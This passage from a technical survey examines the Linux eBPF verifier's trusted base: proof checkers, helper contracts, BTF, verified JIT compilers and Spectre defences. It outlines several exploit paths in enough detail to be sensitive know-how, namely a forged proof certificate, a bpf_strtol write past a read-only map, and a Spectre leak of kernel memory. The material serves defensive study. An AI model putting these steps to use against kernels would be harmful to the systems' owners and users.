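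BCF needs a solver whenever the verifier gets stuck on a program. Proof-Carrying BPF, which Yalu Cai and Santosh Nagarakatte presented in 2026, moves this work to compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier in user space, obtains a refutation wherever the copy gets stuck, and stores all the refutations in the object file. The kernel then only has to check them. However, the copy has to require the same proofs as the kernel's verifier, so a program meant for many kernel versions might need several sets.

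VEP is more ambitious because Wu and colleagues want it to replace the verifier. The programmer annotates the C source with what each function requires and guarantees. Each loop also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every iteration. VEP's tool for C uses the annotations and a solver to prove the program safe. For example, if x is at least 0 and less than 100, the tool has to prove that x is between 0 and 100 after `x = x + 1`, and even this simple proof has 138 lines.

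VEP's compiler then translates the program together with its annotations and proofs, replacing variable names with registers or stack positions. A checker designed for the kernel goes through the resulting bytecode and checks the proofs without a solver. For a loop with an invariant, the checker only needs proofs that the invariant is true at the start and that one iteration preserves it, so it doesn't have to simulate every iteration.

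Wu and colleagues compared VEP with PREVAIL and the Linux 5.15 verifier on 31 safe programs:

| Programs | Linux 5.15 accepted | PREVAIL accepted | VEP accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Linux samples | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 PREVAIL samples | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 C string functions | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 network filter that looks up string keys | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three also rejected ten unsafe programs. VEP's advantage was largest for the string functions, which depend on loops, but Linux 5.15 had neither the `bpf_loop` helper nor open-coded iterators. VEP also needed annotations, which the other two didn't get. The string functions needed 112 lines of annotations for 321 lines of code. The Linux samples needed only 76 lines for 618 lines of code, but the resulting proofs had 64,840 lines. VEP's bytecode checker took 8.4 milliseconds on average for these samples, compared with 0.9 for the Linux verifier.

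*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype that finds the invariants automatically, such as one that relates a loop counter, a packet pointer and the packet's end. The prototype supports only a subset of eBPF. Fink regards the safety policy as a central problem, because it must cover every instruction, helper, kfunc and kernel resource, and developers have to update it as eBPF changes. BCF largely avoids this problem by leaving those rules in the verifier.

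### Thirteen bugs in BCF's checker

An error in the solver does no harm if the kernel rejects the faulty proof, so BCF's security depends on the proof checker. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code and 50 rules. Sun argued that it would be easier to maintain than the verifier, because developers can understand or add one rule without considering the others. He had tested it on proofs from cvc5 and found no memory errors, but testing with valid proofs can't show whether the checker rejects faulty ones.

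When Cai and colleagues formalised the checker in Lean for their own system, Keel, they found 13 bugs:

- One let two kinds of proof step through unchecked, so the checker accepted any equation they contained. Unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all steps in the proofs for 361 of BCF's object files. The proof for the 800-byte program also contains at least one.
- Six were errors in the rules themselves.
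- Four were missing checks on a step's inputs, two of which could make the kernel read through a null pointer.
- Two were other memory errors, including a write past the end of an array on the stack.

One faulty rule simplifies a comparison of two products. It replaces

y · a < x · a

with the condition that y ≠ x, a ≠ 0, and y < x exactly if a > 0. This is correct for ordinary integers, because multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves their order and multiplying by a negative number reverses it.

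Signed 8-bit numbers, however, run only from −128 to 127. With y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64 · 2 wraps around to −128, and the comparison becomes −128 < 0, which is true. But the replacement condition is false, because 2 is positive and 64 is not less than 0, so the rule equates a true statement with a false one.

A proof that can derive "false" in this way can refute any formula, even one that is always true. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that does this without using any part of the verifier's formula, so BCF's checker accepts it for every formula. They also showed that a kernel with this checker accepts forged certificates, which an attacker could use to get unsafe programs past the verifier.

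### A proof checker with its own proof

Keel accepts the same certificate format as BCF. Its version of the faulty rule also requires enough bits for the full product, which means 16 bits for two 8-bit numbers. Cai and colleagues proved three properties in Lean:

- **Soundness.** Every conclusion in an accepted proof follows from the verifier's formula. Since the last conclusion is "false", no values can satisfy the formula.
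- **Memory safety.** Keel's C code never performs an operation that C leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it allocates, even if some of its requests for memory fail.
- **Bounded cost.** Time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Keel sets a budget for each, subtracts from it before any work that depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if a budget runs out. Without such limits, a small certificate that reuses the same terms many times could take exponentially long to check.

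The researchers first wrote the checker as a Lean program and proved its logic sound. The kernel can't run that program, which needs Lean's runtime, so they wrote a second version in a small subset of C that they had defined inside Lean. They proved that this version accepts a certificate only if the Lean program does, then converted it into about 6,600 lines of ordinary C. The proof connecting the two versions is 52,398 lines long and the proof of the resource limits is 12,863, for a total of about ten lines of proof per line of C.

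Replacing BCF's checker with Keel changed none of the verdicts on the 1,588 object files. With either checker, the kernel loaded 1,226 and rejected 362. In separate tests on certificates alone, Keel also accepted 16 valid ones that BCF's checker rejected. It handled 64 million randomly altered certificates without a crash, hang or memory leak.

Overall, Keel was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker in the kernel. The difference comes from the largest 1.4% of certificates, for which the median time fell from 110 to 55 microseconds. Keel stores each term once, so it can compare two terms by their positions alone, whereas BCF's checker may store the same term several times and has to compare terms piece by piece. Keel uses slightly more memory, with a median peak of 13 kilobytes instead of 10.

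Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the Lean proofs and the checker, and therefore the C code that runs in the kernel. The tools also compared BCF's code with the specification to look for bugs, and the researchers confirmed each bug separately. The researchers chose the design and the theorems. They did not have to trust the AI tools' proofs because Lean checked every one.

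### What the kernel still has to trust

Necula and Lee's method required trust in the proof checker and its logical rules. Keel's proofs cover both, but the guarantee still depends on several other things:

- the verifier, which builds the formula
- the definitions of machine arithmetic and of the C subset
- the assumptions about the kernel functions that Keel calls
- the 268-line program that prints the C code
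- the C compiler
- Lean, which checked the proofs

The verifier is the most complicated of these. If it omits an instruction that changes a register, cvc5 may correctly refute a formula that doesn't describe the program. BCF's first set of patches changes almost 1,400 lines in the verifier's main file, including the code that builds these formulas. Neither Keel's proofs nor Agni's proofs about range arithmetic cover that code. BCF also requires a proof only when the verifier is about to reject a program, so the proof checker can't catch an unsafe access that the verifier accepts.

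## What else must be correct once a program has passed?

Much of the code that runs after a program has passed is code the verifier didn't examine. When a program calls a kernel function, the verifier relies on a description of the function's arguments and result, written by kernel developers, instead of analysing the function's code. The processor then runs machine code that the JIT compiler produces from the bytecode, not the bytecode itself. An error in a description, a kernel function or the compiler can therefore make a program unsafe even if the verifier's analysis was correct.

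### The contract of a helper

Kernel developers describe each helper in a small C structure called a prototype, which gives a type for the return value and for each of up to five arguments. `bpf_get_stack`, the helper in the 800-byte program by Cai and colleagues, has this contract:

| Register | Declared type | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | Pointer to context | Checks the register's type |
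| r2 | Pointer to memory, possibly uninitialised | Checks that the program may write there, and treats the memory as initialised after the call |
| r3 | Size of that memory, possibly zero | Checks that every size in the register's range fits |
| r4 | Any number | Checks only that the register is readable |
| r0 | Integer result | Records a range from the negative error codes up to the size |

The verifier assumes that the helper stays within the size in r3 and that its return value falls within the range recorded for r0, but checks neither. If the program passed a size of *n* bytes and the helper wrote *n* + 1, the verifier would still accept an *n*-byte buffer.

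Hung and Amiri Sani show how the verifier looks up the helper prototypes available to programs attached to kernel probes. The code first checks for a few helpers that need a special version for this program type. If it finds no match, it then checks the list for all tracing programs. If the helper isn't there either, the verifier rejects the call.

### A call that changed a constant

The helper `bpf_strtol` converts text to a number and stores the result at an address the program supplies. Until 2024, its contract described this address only as a pointer to a long integer, without recording that the helper writes there. After a report by Lonial Con, Daniel Borkmann found that programs could use such helpers to change read-only maps.

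This undermines the verifier's value tracking. If a map is read-only for both programs and users, the verifier looks up its contents at load time and treats them as constants. A program could exploit that as follows:

1. A user stores the number 4 in a map and makes the map read-only.
2. The program calls `bpf_strtol` with the text "4000" and the address of that number. The verifier checks the address as if the helper only read from it, so it accepts the call.
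3. When the program runs, the helper replaces 4 with 4,000.
4. The program loads the number and uses it as an offset into another map value, 8 bytes long. The verifier has recorded an offset of 4 and accepts a one-byte write there. The write lands almost 4,000 bytes past the end.

The verifier's calculations were all correct for a map that never changes, so a proof about its arithmetic, such as Agni's, would not have revealed the problem. Borkmann's fix marks the argument as memory that the helper writes to, so the verifier now rejects the call in step 2.

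### Contracts for kfuncs

A kfunc has no separate prototype. The developer adds the function to a list, attaches flags to it and registers the list for certain program types. The verifier takes the argument and return types from the kernel's BTF. The flags supply facts that C types don't express. In Linux 6.17, these include:

| Flag | Meaning | What happens if a developer forgets it |
|---|---|---|
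| `KF_ACQUIRE` | The program must release the object it receives | A program can keep the object in memory forever |
| `KF_RELEASE` | The function releases the object passed to it | The verifier still counts the reference as open and rejects correct programs |
| `KF_RET_NULL` | The result may be null | A program can read through a null pointer |
| `KF_TRUSTED_ARGS` | Pointers must be valid and unmodified, and in most cases the program must not have obtained them by following another pointer | The function can receive a pointer to an object that no longer exists |

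For example, `bpf_task_from_pid` takes a process number and returns the kernel's record of that process. BTF supplies the argument and return types, and the flags mark the result as a reference that may be null. After the call, the verifier gives r0 the type "pointer to process record, or null" and adds an entry to its list of open references, as it does for a socket lookup. If the developer had forgotten `KF_RET_NULL`, the verifier would let a program use the result without a null check, and the program could crash the kernel whenever no process had that number.

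Some rules depend on argument names. If a name ends in `__sz`, the verifier treats that argument as the size of the memory the previous argument points to. The verifier does not check any of these declarations against the function's code, so kernel developers have to catch mistakes in code review.

### BTF as a trusted input

Besides types and function signatures, BTF contains annotations that have a special meaning for the verifier, according to Gbadamosi and colleagues. A user supplies the BTF for a program and its maps, while the kernel's BTF comes from the kernel's build. The verifier relies on the kernel's BTF. If the kernel's BTF gave the wrong position for a field, the verifier would check an access to one field and the program would reach another.

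The trusted computing base therefore includes the tools that create this information. During a kernel build, the C compiler writes debugging data, and a program called pahole converts it into BTF. Optimisation can make the compiled code differ from the debugging data. If the compiler removes an unused argument from a function, the later arguments may move to different registers, while the debugging data still shows the original signature. A tracing program attached to that function could then receive a number where BTF lists a pointer. pahole can leave such functions out of the BTF.

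Even accurate BTF can lack information the verifier needs. A C type describes what a pointer points to, but not whether it may be null. The kernel passes null pointers to programs at some raw tracepoints, which are fixed hooks in its code, but the verifier used to assume that pointers passed at raw tracepoints were never null.

The verifier treated pointers passed as tracepoint arguments as never null, so even a program that checked for null could crash the kernel. The verifier removed the check because, under that assumption, its outcome was always the same. The program then read through the null pointer. Because the verifier treated the pointer as trusted, the load also lacked the protection that turns a page fault into a read of zeros. Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi worked on a repair in late 2024, and the kernel now has a hand-written list of tracepoint arguments that may be null.

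### More functions, and bugs inside them

Hung and Amiri Sani counted 175 helpers in Linux 5.15, released in late 2021. Starovoitov's 2024 figures were 211 helpers and 164 kfuncs, a total of 375 functions and more than double the earlier count in under three years. The earlier count leaves out the few kfuncs that Linux 5.15 already had. The number of helpers has stopped growing because developers now add new functions as kfuncs.

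Each function's code must also correctly implement its contract. To test that code, a program must pass the verifier, attach to a hook and run. In a 48-hour test with Syzkaller, the programs that passed had fewer than five instructions on average, and only 3,648 programs ran.

Hung and Amiri Sani's fuzzer BRF uses the contracts to build better tests. It chooses a program type and a helper, then creates each argument according to its declared type. If the helper takes a socket, for example, BRF can have the program read one from its context or first call another helper that returns one. BRF ran eight times as many programs as Syzkaller, and they contained about 27 times as many helper calls. It reached twice as much of the code beneath the verifier, where it found its four vulnerabilities.

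Concurrency errors were the largest group among the defects that Chen and colleagues examined closely, and improving the kind of contract used now would not prevent most of them. A contract describes only what one call to a function needs and returns. The function's locking determines whether two processors can safely run it at the same time, and the verifier never examines that locking.

### When the machine code does something else

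The JIT compiler is also part of the trusted computing base. Major Linux distributions have removed the eBPF interpreter from their kernels, partly because compiled programs run faster, so every eBPF program on those kernels depends on the compiler.

*Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation* (Nelson, 2025) reports a review of every change to five of Linux's JIT compilers between May 2014 and April 2020. In that time, 41 commits fixed 82 errors in the generated code.

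One of these errors affected 32-bit Arm processors. Their registers are half as wide as eBPF's, so the compiler keeps each eBPF register in two of them. To shift a number right by less than 32 bits, the generated code shifts both halves and moves the bits that leave the upper half into the lower one. But in an Arm instruction for shifting right by a constant, a distance of 0 means 32. As a result, the code generated for a shift by 0 set the register to zero instead of leaving it unchanged.

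Suppose r1 holds 8. The program shifts r1 right by 0 and then subtracts it from 8. The verifier correctly records 0, but the processor computes 8. If the program uses the result as an offset into an 8-byte map value, the verifier has approved access to the first byte, but the program accesses the byte just past the end.

In a cruder error, the compiler for 32-bit x86 produced only three bytes of a six-byte instruction. The processor therefore read the next three bytes, which belonged to the following instruction, as part of a number. This also changed the meaning of the code that followed.

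### What a correct compiler has to preserve

Nelson defines correctness by what the rest of the kernel can observe. For every safe program, the bytecode and the machine code must return the same value and make the same accesses to shared memory and calls to kernel functions, in the same order. The machine code must also restore the stack pointer and the other registers that its caller expects to be unchanged.

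A proof can establish this one instruction at a time. Let *s* be a state of the eBPF machine and *m* a state of the processor, and write s ~ m if they match. For each eBPF instruction and the machine code generated for it,

s ~ m and s → s′ ⇒ there is an m′ with m →* m′ and s′ ~ m′,

where → is one eBPF instruction and →* is any number of processor instructions. Both sides must also produce the same events. If the code at the start of the program sets up matching states and every instruction preserves the match, the states still match at the end.

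The definition of "match" covers only those registers that the program may still read. On 32-bit RISC-V processors, the compiler keeps eBPF's r1 in the registers a0 and a1. After a function call, these two contain the function's result, while r1 has no defined value, so the states would never match if the definition covered all registers.

The condition applies only to safe programs. If the verifier wrongly accepts a program, even a perfect compiler faithfully reproduces the unsafe access.

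### A proved compiler outside the kernel

*Jitk* (Wang, Lazar and colleagues, 2014) established such a result for classic BPF and applied it to Seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a process's system calls. OpenSSH, for example, uses Seccomp to limit what an attacker could do after taking over one of its processes.

Because of a bug, CVE-2014-2889, Linux's own compiler for these filters once counted a five-byte jump as six bytes. Another jump could then land one byte past its target, where an attacker could arrange for harmful instructions to start.

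Wang and colleagues wrote their compiler in the proof system Coq, since renamed Rocq. They first tried to translate filters directly into x86 code, but found it hard to prove that the jump distances were right. They then translated filters into Cminor instead, a simple language inside CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Cminor has named jump targets, so the new proof didn't have to deal with jump distances. CompCert's existing proof covered the translation from Cminor to assembly language.

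The result guarantees that the generated code behaves like the filter. A separate check, which also has a proof, rejects filters that jump backwards, access memory they aren't allowed to use, or lack a final return, so every accepted filter terminates. The implementation is 520 lines long and its proof is 2,300.

The compiler was still not suitable for the kernel. Coq converts it into OCaml, which needs its own runtime system, so the compiler ran as a trusted process outside the kernel. Users also had to trust the OCaml compiler, an assembler that had not been proved correct, and 70 lines of code for input and output.

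### Searching for a compiler

JitSynth, a research tool from 2020, generates a compiler from an interpreter for eBPF, an interpreter for the target processor and a definition of when their states match, all supplied by the user. For each eBPF instruction, it searches for a short sequence of processor instructions that has the same effect for every operand and starting state, using a solver to check the candidates. The generated compiler is ordinary C code that can run inside the kernel.

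Trying all sequences would take too long, so JitSynth first tries those that use the same parts of the machine as the instruction being translated. To add a constant to a register, for example, it initially leaves out instructions that access memory. It also builds reusable sequences for loading constants. In a small example, these two measures reduced the search from 493 minutes to 5 seconds.

For 64-bit RISC-V, JitSynth produced code for 87 of the 102 eBPF instructions that existed at the time. The compiler avoided nine bugs that researchers had found in Linux's version. However, the programs it compiled took 1.82 times as long to run on average as those compiled by Linux's version, which is a serious drawback in code that handles every network packet.

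### Checking the compilers Linux uses

In *Specification and verification in the field*, Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020) applied a tool called Jitterbug to the compilers that Linux actually uses. They had learned from a failed attempt, from 2015 to 2017, to prove the correctness of a compiler written directly in x86-64 machine instructions, which they had chosen so that they wouldn't have to trust another compiler. According to Nelson, the proof became too difficult, and kernel developers could not have reviewed the result.

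Jitterbug checks each kind of eBPF instruction separately:

1. It runs the JIT compiler on an instruction whose registers and constants are symbols instead of particular values. This produces a description of every machine-code sequence the compiler could generate for that instruction.
2. It runs a model of eBPF on the instruction and a model of the processor on the generated code, starting from any two matching states.
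3. A solver searches for a case in which the final states don't match or the events differ. If there is none, the compiler handles this instruction correctly for all operands.

The researchers used Lean to prove that these checks, together with similar ones for the start and end of a program, imply correctness for whole programs.

Some instructions take much more work to verify than others. To load a 64-bit constant, the compiler for 64-bit RISC-V can generate 307 kinds of instruction sequences, depending on the constant and the register, while the compiler for x86-64 can generate six. Multiplication and division are hard for the solver, so Jitterbug treats them as unknown functions. If eBPF and the processor both divide the same two numbers, the results are equal however division is defined. The proof then needs only a few general rules, such as that the order of factors doesn't matter in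 multiplication.

| Compiler | Lines of C | Lines of specification | Median time per instruction | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-V, 32-bit | 1,964 | 336 | 55 seconds | 7 minutes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | 1,862 | 284 | 24 seconds | 2.1 hours |
| Arm, 32-bit | 1,620 | 192 | 99 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Arm, 64-bit | 1,025 | 163 | 23 seconds | 2 minutes |
| x86, 32-bit | 1,683 | 185 | 109 seconds | 8 minutes |
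| x86, 64-bit | 1,382 | 182 | 27 seconds | 3 minutes |

The researchers wrote a new compiler, the first in the table, in a small language made for Jitterbug and converted it to C. Linux accepted it in 2020 after five rounds of review. They also found 16 previously unknown bugs in the other five compilers. Linux adopted the fixes, along with 12 patches that made the generated code faster or shorter. A simpler checker by the same group had already found 15 bugs in two compilers.

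One bug came from an easily misread passage in the RISC-V manual about how far a certain pair of instructions can jump on 64-bit processors. The manual now gives the exact range.

Jitterbug was also fast enough to help with ordinary development. When another developer proposed longer jumps for the 64-bit RISC-V compiler in December 2019, the researchers translated the patches and checked them within days.

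### What the instruction-by-instruction proofs omit

An early version of Jitterbug's correctness condition missed two errors in the new compiler, as did the kernel's tests. The compiler allowed 32 tail calls instead of 33, and it didn't align the stack as RISC-V requires. The researchers found both errors after completing the condition. A proof can only rule out errors that violate the condition it uses, and Jitterbug's final condition still leaves out several things.

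The most important omission concerns jumps. One eBPF instruction can become several machine instructions, so to translate jumps the compiler needs a table of the machine address for each position in the bytecode. Jitterbug assumes that this table is correct and that the compiler puts the pieces of code together properly. Nelson found that the condition would have caught 80 of the 82 old bugs. The other two were errors in building the table.

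For the five existing compilers, the researchers also translated the C code by hand into Rosette, the language Jitterbug works with. A mistake in translation could hide a bug. These translations leave out tail calls, support for some older processors and an optimisation that saves fewer registers. The new compiler's proof includes tail calls, but the tool that converts the compiler to C has no proof. The researchers partly made up for this by checking that the C functions for encoding instructions produce the same bytes as the originals.

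Jitterbug's proof doesn't cover kernel functions either. It models a call to one as an event with an arbitrary result, so it can show that the machine code passes the right arguments to `bpf_strtol`, but not that `bpf_strtol` has the right contract. The proof also assumes that the kernel manages the instruction cache and memory permissions correctly, and it doesn't cover leaks through the processor's timing.

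### Proofs down to the C code on small devices

Researchers have closed more of these gaps for RIOT, an operating system for small networked devices. These devices rarely have hardware that protects one program's memory from another, and they have no room for a verifier like Linux's. RIOT's eBPF virtual machine uses a tiny verifier and checks each memory access while the program runs. The user must declare in advance which memory regions the program may access.

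CertrBPF is a version of this virtual machine with a machine-checked proof. *End-to-end Mechanized Proof of an eBPF Virtual Machine for Micro-controllers* describes how CertrBPF's developers used Coq to write a specification and derive the C code from it. They used CompCert's formal definition of C, so the memory safety theorem applies to the C code itself. Jitterbug's results for existing compilers, by contrast, apply to a translation of those compilers' C code.

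CertrBPF is slow because it is an interpreter. In 2024, some of its developers presented a JIT compiler for the same virtual machine, again with a proof that extends to the C code. It compiles some instructions and leaves the rest to the interpreter. This keeps the run-time checks on memory accesses, which Linux avoids by relying on its verifier. Neither CertrBPF nor the JIT compiler is part of Linux.

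### Which compilers in Linux have a proof today?

Six of Linux's JIT compilers, those for 32-bit and 64-bit RISC-V, Arm and x86, have some proof of correctness. The one for 32-bit RISC-V has the most complete proof, but few servers or phones use such processors. The Jitterbug study did not include the compilers for s390x, PowerPC, MIPS or SPARC.

All six proofs describe the code as of around 2020. The University of Washington now keeps the project's web page, UNSAT's *Jitterbug*, "for historical reference only". The proofs do not cover features that Linux has added since, such as loops with a time limit and functions with more than five arguments. The indirect jumps added in November 2025 seem especially relevant, because they need the machine addresses of many possible targets, and Jitterbug's proofs depend on the assumption that the table of such addresses is correct.

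New proofs would also need an up-to-date definition of eBPF. *Formalizing the Linux eBPF Core ISA* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides one in Rocq for all 153 instructions that don't involve concurrency. Jitterbug's developers counted 115 kinds of instruction in 2020, though the two counts may not follow the same rules. Yuan and colleagues ran Linux's official tests on their definition and found mistakes in their first version. They also found previously unknown bugs in Linux's eBPF code, and their patches are now in the kernel. They haven't proved any of Linux's JIT compilers correct, but such a proof could start from their tested definition.

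Processors have fast instructions with no eBPF equivalent, so the JIT compiler often produces slower code than it could. *Kops* (2026) proposes letting a module add a new operation in two forms: a sequence of ordinary eBPF instructions for the verifier to check, and separate machine code for the processor to run. The verifier's result applies to the running program only if the two forms behave alike, so each module would need its own evidence that they do.

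## Does a verified program stay safe when the processor speculates?

The verifier models a processor that finishes each instruction before starting the next. Real processors produce the same results but can start instructions before earlier ones have finished. Suppose a conditional jump depends on a value in main memory, which can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. While it waits, the processor saves its registers, predicts which way the jump will go, and starts executing the instructions there. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was right, the processor keeps the results; otherwise, it restores the saved registers and takes the other branch.

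However, the processor doesn't undo everything. A load during a wrong guess copies data into the cache, a small, fast memory. The copy stays there, so later loads of the same data are measurably faster. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can use this timing difference to read secrets.

Take a program that reads an unsigned number *n*, exits if *n* is greater than 7, and otherwise loads byte *n* of an 8-byte map value. The verifier establishes that

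n ≤ 7 ⇒ the load stays in bounds.

This is true, but the processor may start the load before it has checked whether *n* ≤ 7. If *n* is 5,000, the load briefly fetches a byte from elsewhere in the kernel's memory. The program can then use one bit of that byte to choose which of two permitted places to read. When the check fails, the processor discards the byte, but the place the program read is still in the cache, so timing a read of each place reveals the bit.

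The verifier's proof is still correct, but it is based on the official behaviour of the program's instructions. That behaviour covers registers and memory, not the contents of the cache. Kocher and colleagues write that speculation violates the assumptions behind several security methods, including static analysis, and they expect a sound solution to require changes to processors.

### eBPF in the first Spectre attacks

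Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, independently published the same discovery. The attack, now called Spectre variant 1, needs kernel code that checks an attacker-controlled index against a bound and then performs suitable loads. Horn had not found a usable example in the kernel's existing code. But ordinary users could load eBPF socket filters at the time, so attackers could supply the code themselves.

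Horn's demonstration ran with normal user rights on a standard Linux configuration. After about four seconds of preparation, it read kernel memory on an Intel server processor at around 2,000 bytes per second. The attack worked there with either the eBPF interpreter or the JIT compiler, but on one AMD processor it needed the JIT compiler, which was off by default.

Linux has since added several defences to eBPF. In the code merged for Linux 6.17, the verifier skips its defences if the administrator has turned off processor mitigations or if the loader has `CAP_PERFMON`, the capability for performance monitoring. A loader with `CAP_PERFMON` can already use tracing programs to read kernel memory. A network service that has `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_NET_ADMIN` but not `CAP_PERFMON` gets the same defences as an ordinary user.

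### Masking array indexes

In January 2018, Starovoitov changed array maps so that an index stays within the array's allocated memory even if the processor wrongly guesses that it passed the bounds check. The kernel rounds the array's size up to a power of two and, after the bounds check, applies a mask to the index with a bitwise "and". An array of 5 entries grows to 8, and its mask is 7, or binary 111. An index of 12, or binary 1100, becomes 4, which is a valid entry. An index of 13 becomes 5, which lies in the padding and contains zero. The processor has to calculate the "and" before it can use the result as an index, so a wrong guess doesn't bypass the mask.

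The mask adds one fast instruction per lookup and uses some extra memory. At worst, an array almost doubles in size, for example from 1,025 entries to 2,048. The mask doesn't cause the verifier to reject any programs. The patch rounded up arrays for unprivileged users only, but Starovoitov considered the mask fast enough to apply it to per-processor arrays for root as well. The patch also added a mask to tail calls by unprivileged programs, since they use an index to look up an array entry.

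### Limiting pointer arithmetic

A program can also get a pointer to a map value and add an offset to it, which involves no array index. After a report from Horn, Borkmann extended the defence to this case in January 2019. The verifier calculates a limit for the offset and inserts instructions that replace any offset outside the limit with zero. With a limit of 7, they work as follows:

| Step | Offset 5 | Offset 100 |
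|---|---|---|
| Subtract the offset from the limit | 2 | −93 |
| "Or" the result with the offset | 7 | −25 |
| Change the sign | −7 | 25 |
| Shift right by 63, copying the sign bit | −1 (all ones) | 0 |
| "And" the result with the offset | 5 | 0 |

The "or" in the second step catches negative offsets, which the subtraction alone would not catch. None of the steps is a jump, so the processor has no branch to predict.

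The first limits were too loose because they reflected how far a pointer could move inside the map value, even when the verifier knew that the offset was much smaller. In a 1,000-byte map value, the mask might allow an offset of 999 when the register could hold at most 4. According to *Tighten speculative pointer arithmetic mask*, a wrong guess by the processor could therefore move a pointer out of bounds by up to one byte less than the size of the map value. The fix sets the limit to the largest offset that the verifier has determined the register can hold.

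The extra instructions take little time, but the method excludes some programs. Each addition in the bytecode gets a single mask, even if several paths lead to it. If the register contains a pointer on one path and a number on another, no single limit is right for both, so Borkmann made the verifier reject the program. Jin, Gaidis and Kemerlis (2024) found in *BeeBox* that an unprivileged user couldn't load one of the Katran load balancer's programs, because it calculates a pointer differently for IPv4 and IPv6 packets. These rules apply only to loaders without `CAP_PERFMON`.

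### Simulating wrong guesses

Masks keep offsets small, but they don't help if the program uses a number as a pointer. The verifier normally rules this out by following each path separately. In the earlier example, a program sets a flag to 1 only if its pointer is valid, then tests the flag before using the pointer. During speculation, the processor can guess the two tests inconsistently and execute the code for a valid pointer while the register contains something else.

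Since Linux 5.13, released in 2021, the verifier has also simulated the processor's wrong branch guesses when checking programs loaded without `CAP_PERFMON`. When it can prove that a jump always goes one way, it still follows the other branch and marks that path as speculative. If the program does anything forbidden there, the verifier rejects it, even though a normal run could never take that path.

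Checking speculative paths doesn't slow down accepted programs, but it can make verification take much longer. Jin and colleagues wrote a program of 47 instructions, 23 of them conditional jumps. When the verifier ignored speculative paths, it accepted the program after processing 611 instructions. When it included them, it exceeded its limit of one million.

Many ordinary programs fail too. Luis Gerhorst and colleagues analysed 364 object files from projects such as Cilium, the tracing toolkit BCC and the kernel's own tests, and found that the defence would affect 31% to 54% of the programs if it applied to all of them. In practice, the kernel doesn't apply the defence to many tracing and profiling programs, because they need `CAP_PERFMON` anyway.

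### When a load overtakes a store

A processor can also speculate without a branch, by starting a load before determining whether an earlier store, not yet written to memory, has the same address. If the processor predicts that the addresses differ but they match, the load briefly receives the old contents. This is Spectre variant 4, which became public in May 2018.

In eBPF, the danger lies in reusing a stack slot:

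1. The program stores a number in the slot.
2. It replaces the number with a valid pointer.
3. It loads the slot and reads from the address it contains.

The verifier correctly records a pointer in step 3. But if the processor runs the load before the store in step 2, it uses the old number, which the program's author chose, as an address.

To prevent this, the verifier inserts a speculation barrier after stores to the stack that involve pointers. A barrier, such as `lfence` on Intel and AMD processors, is an instruction that makes the processor finish all earlier work before it starts anything later. On 64-bit Arm processors, Linux relies on a firmware setting for variant 4 instead of inserting barriers. The defence again applies only to loaders without `CAP_PERFMON`.

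Barriers can make programs much slower, though they don't cause rejections. In small tests on Linux 6.1, Jin and colleagues found that the eBPF defences together added 270% to the running time of a program that used the stack heavily. Their other small tests showed no significant slowdown, which suggests that the stack barriers were responsible. The defences also added 112% on average to Katran's processing time per packet, and always more than 70%. Compilers save values to the stack when they run out of registers, so large programs like Katran's can hardly avoid these stores.

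### VeriFence: barriers instead of rejections

Gerhorst, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *VeriFence*, proposed using barriers against variant 1 as well. The verifier still simulates wrong guesses, but if it finds something forbidden on a speculative path, it inserts a barrier before that instruction and stops following the path. Gerhorst's commit message gives an example in which both *A* and *B* are always true:

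1. If *A* is true, exit.
2. Call the function *f*.
3. If *B* is true, exit.
4. Do something unsafe.

A normal run exits at step 1. After two wrong guesses, the processor could reach step 4. If *f* also does something forbidden during speculation, the verifier inserts a barrier before step 2. The processor must finish step 1 before passing the barrier, so it detects the wrong guess and exits. Steps 3 and 4 are then unreachable on this path, even during speculation, so the verifier doesn't need to examine them. It separately checks any other path that reaches step 3 without passing the barrier.

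VeriFence reduced the share of application programs that were rejected from 54% to zero. The team presented the method to kernel developers in September 2024 in *Mitigating Spectre-PHT using Speculation Barriers in Linux eBPF*, and Gerhorst posted the first patches in February 2025. In May, *Leading items* questioned whether the benefit would justify a more complex verifier, because the BPF developers had largely given up on unprivileged programs. Starovoitov nevertheless merged the patches in June, and Linux 6.17 included them.

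The cover letter in Starovoitov's *Merge branch 'bpf-mitigate-spectre-v1-using-barriers'* reports slowdowns relative to a kernel with its mitigations switched off. Tracing and profiling programs took 0% to 62% longer to run. The load balancer Loxilb handled traffic in SCTP, a less common transport protocol, 14% more slowly, but TCP traffic showed no significant slowdown. These figures include the effect of the existing barriers against variant 4. The new barriers slow only programs that the verifier would previously have rejected.

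According to Gerhorst, the programs that still fail are very complex or access the stack at a variable position. He withdrew a patch for variable stack accesses, partly because none of the real programs in his tests needed it. Jin and colleagues, however, cite Cilium as a project that breaks because of such accesses. The two teams may have tested different programs or versions.

The change also weakened the protection on some processors. The old defence rejected dangerous programs on every architecture, but a barrier works only if the JIT compiler can produce one. Gerhorst believed that MIPS was the only architecture known to be affected, and Linux disables unprivileged eBPF there by default. For several less common architectures, he could not determine whether the processors are vulnerable or have a suitable instruction. The kernel could have kept rejecting programs on them, but he expected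 most of those rejections to be unnecessary.

In September 2025, syzbot (2025), in *WARNING in maybe_exit_scc*, traced a kernel warning in a test version of Linux 6.17 to the new code.

### BeeBox: a region with nothing to steal

BeeBox lets the processor guess wrongly but keeps secrets out of the program's reach. Jin and colleagues give each user a 4-gigabyte region of kernel address space that contains the programs' stacks, maps and copies of the data they may see. A program doesn't hold full addresses into this region, only 32-bit offsets. Before each access, the machine code clears the upper half of the register and adds the region's starting address *B*, which it keeps in a register that the program can't change:

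address = B + (p mod 2³²).

The result lies inside the region whatever value *p* has, so the verifier no longer has to simulate wrong guesses or reject pointers that differ between paths.

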